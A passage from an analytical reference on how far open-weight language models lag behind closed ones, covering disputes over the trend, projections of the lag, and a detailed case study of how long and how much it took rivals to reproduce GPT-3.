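of progress. If a tester gave a closed model ten million tokens and an open-weight model two million, the error could be larger than any hacking lag in the table. Equal budgets avoid most of this problem, though a larger budget may still help one model more than another. AISI checked for this by repeating its short tasks with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks in its collection. The closed models that matched V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 stayed the same.

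### Is the lag getting shorter?

Analysts also disagree about the trend. SemiAnalysis concludes that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, and AISI finds that the hacking lag narrowed between 2025 and 2026. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes the gap as widening slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, but the two estimates cover periods too different to compare.

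Whether the lag appears to be shrinking or growing depends on where the series starts. On ECI, the threshold lag fell from 14.8 months for GPT-4 to 4.3 for o1-preview, which R1 matched, then rose to 8.0 for GPT-5 and was 7.5 for GPT-5.2 Pro. The lag has therefore halved if the series starts with GPT-4 but nearly doubled if it starts with R1.

Two indexes can give opposite trends in the lag, even with the same start and end points. The table compares R1 with Kimi K3, using the lag on the day each model's weights came out.

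| Follower | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |

The lag shrank by about a quarter on one index and more than quadrupled on the other. Most of the disagreement comes from R1. On ECI, R1 scored higher than o1-preview, so its lag starts with the full o1 on 17 December 2024. Raschka's 130-day lag for R1 starts with the release of o1-preview, which evidently scored at least as high as R1 on the Progress Index. Either ranking is defensible because R1's results against o1-preview are mixed, but an 18-month trend shouldn't depend on which ranking is used.

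Raschka's other figures show no steady trend either. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, a shorter lag than R1's or K3's, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. yaroslavvb's series shows a much clearer decline, but it starts from the widest gap on record. The lag falls from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026.

Published lags can differ because studies choose different eras and different first models. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each. For every era, it scales the results on each benchmark so that the best is 100, then averages the benchmarks with equal weight. It then measures how long open models took to catch up with the first closed model of the era.

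Using separate tests is reasonable because benchmarks saturate, but it leaves only three data points for the trend, and each has reasonable alternatives.

| Era | SemiAnalysis' comparison | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B, about 17 months | GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3 70B, about 13.6 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview to the updated R1, 8.5 months | o1-preview to the original R1, 4.3 months |
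| Agents | Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6, 4.8 months | GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2, 6.1 months |

SemiAnalysis' own comparisons give lags of 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, which looks like halving, but the alternative comparisons give 13.6, 4.3 and 6.1 months, a sharp fall followed by a rise.

The evidence for the first alternative is that Llama 3 70B had beaten the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on ECI by April 2024, so it had very probably overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo by then. Among reasoning models, the original R1 scored 12.1 points below the target on SemiAnalysis' composite, but above o1-preview on ECI. If SemiAnalysis took the target score from the full o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, the lag should be measured from that release, and the updated R1 caught up 5.7 months later.

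SemiAnalysis reports the agent-era lag against two closed models. It treats Opus 4.5 as the start of the era because users found it more reliable, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, scored higher on its tests. The wait fell by half from the previous era with Opus 4.5 as the target, but by about 30% with GPT-5.2.

SemiAnalysis also reports that leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. Dividing its catch-up times by these intervals gives about 2.4 release cycles in the first era, 2.2 in the second, and 2.9 or 3.7 in the third. Open models now catch up in fewer months, but at least as many leading closed models come out in the meantime as before. This fits Mozilla's description of a gap that resets with every release cycle.

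Including Kimi K3, the newest model in SemiAnalysis' comparison, would make the fall look even steeper. K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis' agent tests, and its weights came out 48 days after Fable 5. On ECI, however, no open-weight model had matched Fable 5 by 1 September 2026. SemiAnalysis' staff also still preferred Fable 5 for daily work, which suggests that the company's composite score doesn't measure something they care about.

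**Which ability.** AISI has better evidence that the lag is narrowing, because it used only the 70 short tasks that allow a comparison with its earlier results. On these tasks, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, while V4 Pro was five months behind and GLM-5.2 four. On the long attacks, both models' lags would fit within the 2025 range, so the evidence for narrowing comes only from the short tasks and from two models.

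AISI's finding is compatible with a growing general lag. R1 was close to the frontier on the maths and science questions that dominated general tests in early 2025, while open-weight models from that year were still at least six months behind at hacking. Later open-weight models could have narrowed the gap at hacking while falling further behind at other tasks. Barry's longer lag for GLM-5.3 in October doesn't show that the hacking lag had started to grow again, because Epoch AI's cyber index uses different tests from AISI's.

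### Projecting the trend

The disagreement matters most when someone extends a trend into the future. Mozilla's estimate compares time horizons and implies that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag is

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

But the open models' horizon was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would draw level after

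log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = 10.7 months

or around the summer of 2027. This is a calculation from Mozilla's figures and not Mozilla's own forecast. Closed models have also repeatedly jumped ahead just as others caught up, and a constant doubling time leaves no room for such jumps.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects the American closed developers to pull clearly ahead, because they can learn from the many people who use their agents at work and because some Chinese developers may soon struggle to raise money. He expects funding problems to show up in the models' abilities three to nine months later. He also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks might not show the lead growing at first.

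Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the lag on the Artificial Analysis index to predict when an open model would reach the frontier. On the predicted date, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

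## What does a lag say about how hard a model was to reproduce?

It is tempting to read a long lag as a sign of difficulty. If nobody matched a model for two years, it must have been hard to build, or its developer must have kept some essential know-how secret. That inference has four premises:

- other developers tried to reproduce the model
- they began as soon as they learned of it
- they had the money and the chips
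- they released what they built soon after finishing it

If any of these is false, the lag includes time when nobody was working on the problem, or when somebody had already solved it. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, is the best-documented test case. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities traced the models that followed it, and drew on interviews and emails with about 17 people who had worked on large language models.

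### The models that followed GPT-3

Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, and if its developer had used at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total, to train it to predict text. Because this definition is based mainly on compute, it includes some models that were probably worse than GPT-3, such as Google's LaMDA-PT. By September 2022 Cottier had found 12 such models besides GPT-3. The table lists ten of them, with Cottier's estimates of when training finished.

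| Model | Developer | Training finished | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better | Nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | About May 2021 | Perhaps as good, in Korean | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | Similar | Nobody outside |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | About July 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
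| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | About July 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese | Nobody outside |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | About September 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese | Nobody outside |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | Similar | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | Probably better | Applicants, on request |

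The first private match for GPT-3 took seven months, and the first downloadable one took 23, or about 25 if we count only models that anyone can download. Difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because seven companies or partnerships had already built a GPT-3-like model before Meta released OPT-175B, and none had made the weights widely accessible.

Even the date when people learned of a match can be misleading. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, came out in December 2021, a year after the date on the model's documentation. An observer relying on published papers would have put DeepMind's lag at about 19 months instead of seven.

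Whether OPT-175B matched GPT-3 is also doubtful. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) compared the models on 16 language tasks and found them roughly equal on ten. Cottier put OPT's average accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's, just inside the 2% tolerance, but had chosen that tolerance partly because Meta's team called the two models comparable. After readers objected that OPT was much worse in practical use, Cottier replied that if the study were started again, it probably wouldn't count OPT as a successful replication. Test procedure can also change scores by much more than 2%. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, found that scoring the full text of a multiple-choice answer instead of its letter could raise results as much as going from 6.7 billion weights to 175 billion.

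### Who tried, and when did they start?

Cottier knew of only two projects that explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3. Meta ran one, and EleutherAI ran the other, GPT-NeoX, which did not succeed. The other developers were doing their own research and happened to produce similar models.

Many groups had little reason to spend millions of dollars reproducing GPT-3, because OpenAI sold access to it through an API. *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, another part of Cottier's study, notes that OpenAI reviewed customers' applications and limited their speed, but adds that many users may have been satisfied with this access.

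Google could have built one sooner. Iulia Turc, a former engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did, but it was unclear whether they would have made it a priority. Cottier attributes most of the 18-month wait for PaLM to Google's lack of interest in scaling up language models.

DeepMind, by contrast, had a head start. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, also by Cottier, quotes Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Irving said the scale-up began soon afterwards, months before OpenAI published GPT-3, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Gopher's seven-month lag therefore doesn't measure how long DeepMind needed to build it.

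### Money and chips

Cottier concluded that limited access to compute held groups back most, followed by a shortage of people who could train and debug models of this size, and that data was a minor obstacle. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), or $49 million including experiments and failed attempts. For a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though the interval runs from three to 81.

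EleutherAI's experience fits this ranking. VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3* reports that the group first planned to use processors that Google lent to researchers for free, but concluded that training a model of GPT-3's size on them would take more than two years. CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, then offered its hardware, and EleutherAI hoped to deliver a model as soon as August 2021. A worldwide shortage of graphics processors halted the work, and by August the group had nothing to release.

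Waiting also made the job cheaper. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, mainly because Meta used newer chips. If the cost had fallen steadily over the 23 months, it would have halved every

23 / log₂(12 / 1.7) = 8.2 months

A group with $3 million, a quarter of GPT-3's cost, could then have afforded the run after about 16 months without learning anything new about training, so a lag measured in such a period partly reflects the price of chips.

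Money can also replace some skill. Cottier thinks that only the top three to seven AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford more failed runs and less efficient training. Any estimate of how hard GPT-3 was to reproduce should therefore specify a budget.

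### Calendar time and effort time

Effort time runs from the start of a serious attempt to a finished model. The lags in this reference are calendar times, which include two other periods:

calendar time = wait before starting + effort time + wait before release

The table applies this to the four GPT-3 followers whose start is reasonably well documented, counting in months from GPT-3's publication.

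| Model | Wait before starting | Effort time | Wait before release | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | About −7 | Up to 14 | 12, to the paper only | About 19 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | About 7 | About 13 | Less than 1 | No match |
| OPT-175B | About 17 | About 2.5 | Almost 4 | About 23 |
| BLOOM | About 12 | About 13 | Little or none | About 25 |

Meta's project took 78 days, about a ninth of the 23-month lag. By the same measure, OpenAI's project to build GPT-3 took 92 days, so the copy took only two weeks less than the original. Neither figure includes earlier research.

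The 78 days include only about two weeks before the final run began, so Meta must already have had much of what it needed. Zhang, Roller and colleagues mention earlier Meta models with up to 13 billion dense weights, and they took most of their settings from the GPT-3 paper. The 78 days are therefore a fair estimate of how long an experienced, well-equipped team needed to follow a published recipe in late 2021, though a less experienced team might have needed far longer.

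*OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, dates it from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, or 63 days, though one of Meta's researchers gives 56. The computation itself needed much less. Meta used 992 chips, each doing about 1.47 × 10^14 operations a second, and the run took 4.3 × 10^23 operations, so

4.3 × 10^23 / (992 × 1.47 × 10^14) = 2.9 million seconds, or 34 days

Much of the remaining time went on breakdowns and restarts. Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures. Training also sometimes became unstable, so they had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. These difficulties were real, but they are normal when running a thousand chips for two months, and they don't suggest that OpenAI was hiding an essential idea.

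BLOOM took much longer, but its developers had a different goal. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a model for 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, built by hundreds of volunteers and researchers in 30 working groups, who also drew up rules for handling the data. The project began after a grant of computing time on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM's model card, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), dates the project from May 2021 to May 2022 and gives an estimated release date of 11 July. The training run took about three and a half months. Treating the whole year as the effort needed to match GPT-3 would count the work of supporting many languages and coordinating the working groups as part of the difficulty.

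Gopher is the opposite case, because its effort time may have been twice its lag. A short lag is evidence that a model was easy to reproduce only if the follower started after the target's publication.

### Attempts that failed, and attempts nobody heard of

GPT-NeoX-20B finished training in January 2022 with 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3, and performed worse than GPT-3. Its developers worked on it outside their day jobs. In a retrospective, EleutherAI recalls a year of shipping delays, debugging and crashes, and says some of the crashes happened because the team forgot to clear a full disk. Several leaders then left for other employers.

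EleutherAI's attempt to reproduce GPT-3 ended partly because other groups had released models as large by the end of 2022, and it no longer saw a need to train one. Recording the attempt as a plain failure therefore overstates the difficulty, but leaving it out means counting only the attempt that worked. Meta's successful attempt took 2.5 months, while the two explicit attempts together took almost 16 months to produce that one success. Neither number is a good estimate of difficulty, since a month of volunteers' evenings isn't comparable with a month of full-time work on Meta's cluster, but the sixfold difference shows how much including one failed attempt can change the result.

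The number of attempts also affects the lag directly. Suppose N groups work independently, and each succeeds at a constant rate of λ per month. The expected wait for the first success is

1 / (N × λ) months

A six-month lag could mean that one group was working on a problem that takes a single group six months on average, or that ten groups were working on one that takes a single group five years on average. Outsiders rarely know how many groups were trying. Companies seldom announce abandoned projects, and Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had built GPT-3-like models in secret.

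### What did publication give away?

Even a full record of attempts, start dates and budgets wouldn't show how much OpenAI helped its rivals by publishing. That also depends on the hypothetical wait without the paper:

effect of publication = wait without it − wait with it

Nobody can observe the wait without publication, but Cottier tried to estimate it. In one approach, the study asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 and combined three answers. The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, which is 25 months after the actual publication. Allowing for the fact that leading models often sit well above that trend reduced this to two months. One researcher's offhand remark suggested about 12. Cottier gave them weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

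0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 90% interval is five to 17 months, and Cottier says it should probably be wider. The answer depends heavily on the weights, since the two estimates from the compute trend are almost two years apart.

Cottier also judged what rivals would have done without GPT-3. The best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. This implies that the wait for Gopher would have been 13 months without GPT-3, with a range of eight to 25. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier says the evidence can't show how much of the speed-up came from the GPT-3 paper and how much from insider knowledge or the excitement that followed, which grew most when people began showing on Twitter what the API could do.

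The study also estimates the effects of smaller pieces of know-how. Cottier guesses that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months. The settings that OpenAI did publish may have saved EleutherAI one month, though the estimate in a more detailed part of the study is two weeks. Cottier admits that many of the study's conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. But if the two-week figure for Meta is even roughly right, unpublished code accounts for very little of a 23-month lag. Part of the reason is that Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all used software that Nvidia had released for training very large models, so the missing know-how no longer had to come from OpenAI.

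### Comparing published and unpublished methods

Comparing models whose developers explained their methods with models whose developers didn't can give a misleading measure of how publication affects lag. For example, comparing GPT-3 with o1 would suggest that secrecy made copying faster. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings in detail but disclosed almost nothing about how it trained o1. Yet a downloadable model matched o1-preview on most tests within 130 days, while matching GPT-3 took about two years.

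A better explanation is that the two cases differ in almost everything else. A GPT-3 follower had to pay for a huge training run from scratch, whereas DeepSeek could add a few days of reinforcement learning to a strong model it already had. By 2024, the field also had more money and many more capable developers.

A larger sample would average out some of these differences, but not the effect of developers choosing which methods to hide. They have more reason to hide a method that is valuable and easy to copy, and those same traits may shorten its lag. An analyst should at least compare models from the same period that needed similar budgets, and record how many rivals were trying to reproduce each one.

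Another study design follows a single model as its developer discloses more about it, first in an announcement and then in a paper. If rivals' hiring, chip orders or code changed sharply after the paper, and not after the announcement, the paper probably mattered. Leaks make it harder to date when rivals learned about a model. Cottier cites a press article that seems to mention OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the announcement. Staff who change employers can also bring knowledge to rivals well before any paper appears.

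Independent discoveries offer some evidence of how long the field would have taken to reach a finding if nobody had published it. In January 2022 EleutherAI let GPT-NeoX-20B train for longer than planned because it kept improving. Two months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper explained why by showing that developers had been training large models on too little text. EleutherAI had independently seen a hint of this result but recognised it only in hindsight, so it isn't clear that the field would have made the finding soon without DeepMind.

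An experiment would give clearer evidence. Two teams with equal skills and budgets would try to reproduce the same model, but only one would get the unpublished details. This would be expensive at GPT-3's scale, since Cottier estimates OPT-175B's total compute cost at about $6 million. One pair of teams would also provide little evidence. Smaller models would allow more pairs, but the problems that delayed Meta so much may not appear when training on a few dozen chips.

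### What an estimate of difficulty should report

An estimate meant to show how hard a model was to reproduce, or what its publication gave away, should include these facts:

- **The start of serious work**, and what marks it, such as a grant, a first experiment or the first code.
- **The date the follower finished training**, separately from its announcement and the release of its weights.
- **The team's experience, chips and full budget**, including failed runs. Zhang, Roller and colleagues put OPT-175B's total cost at about twice that of the final run, but Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* notes that experiments can sometimes take ten times the resources of the final run.
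- **What the team could draw on when it started**: papers, settings, code, data, the target's outputs, and colleagues who had worked on the target.
- **All known attempts**, including those that failed, stopped or are still running, and how the analyst searched for them.
- **The match rule**, and whether the analyst fixed it before seeing the follower's scores.
- **The estimated wait without publication**, with a range and the reasoning behind it. An analyst who can't estimate this can still publish the lag, but only as a measure of when an equal model became available.
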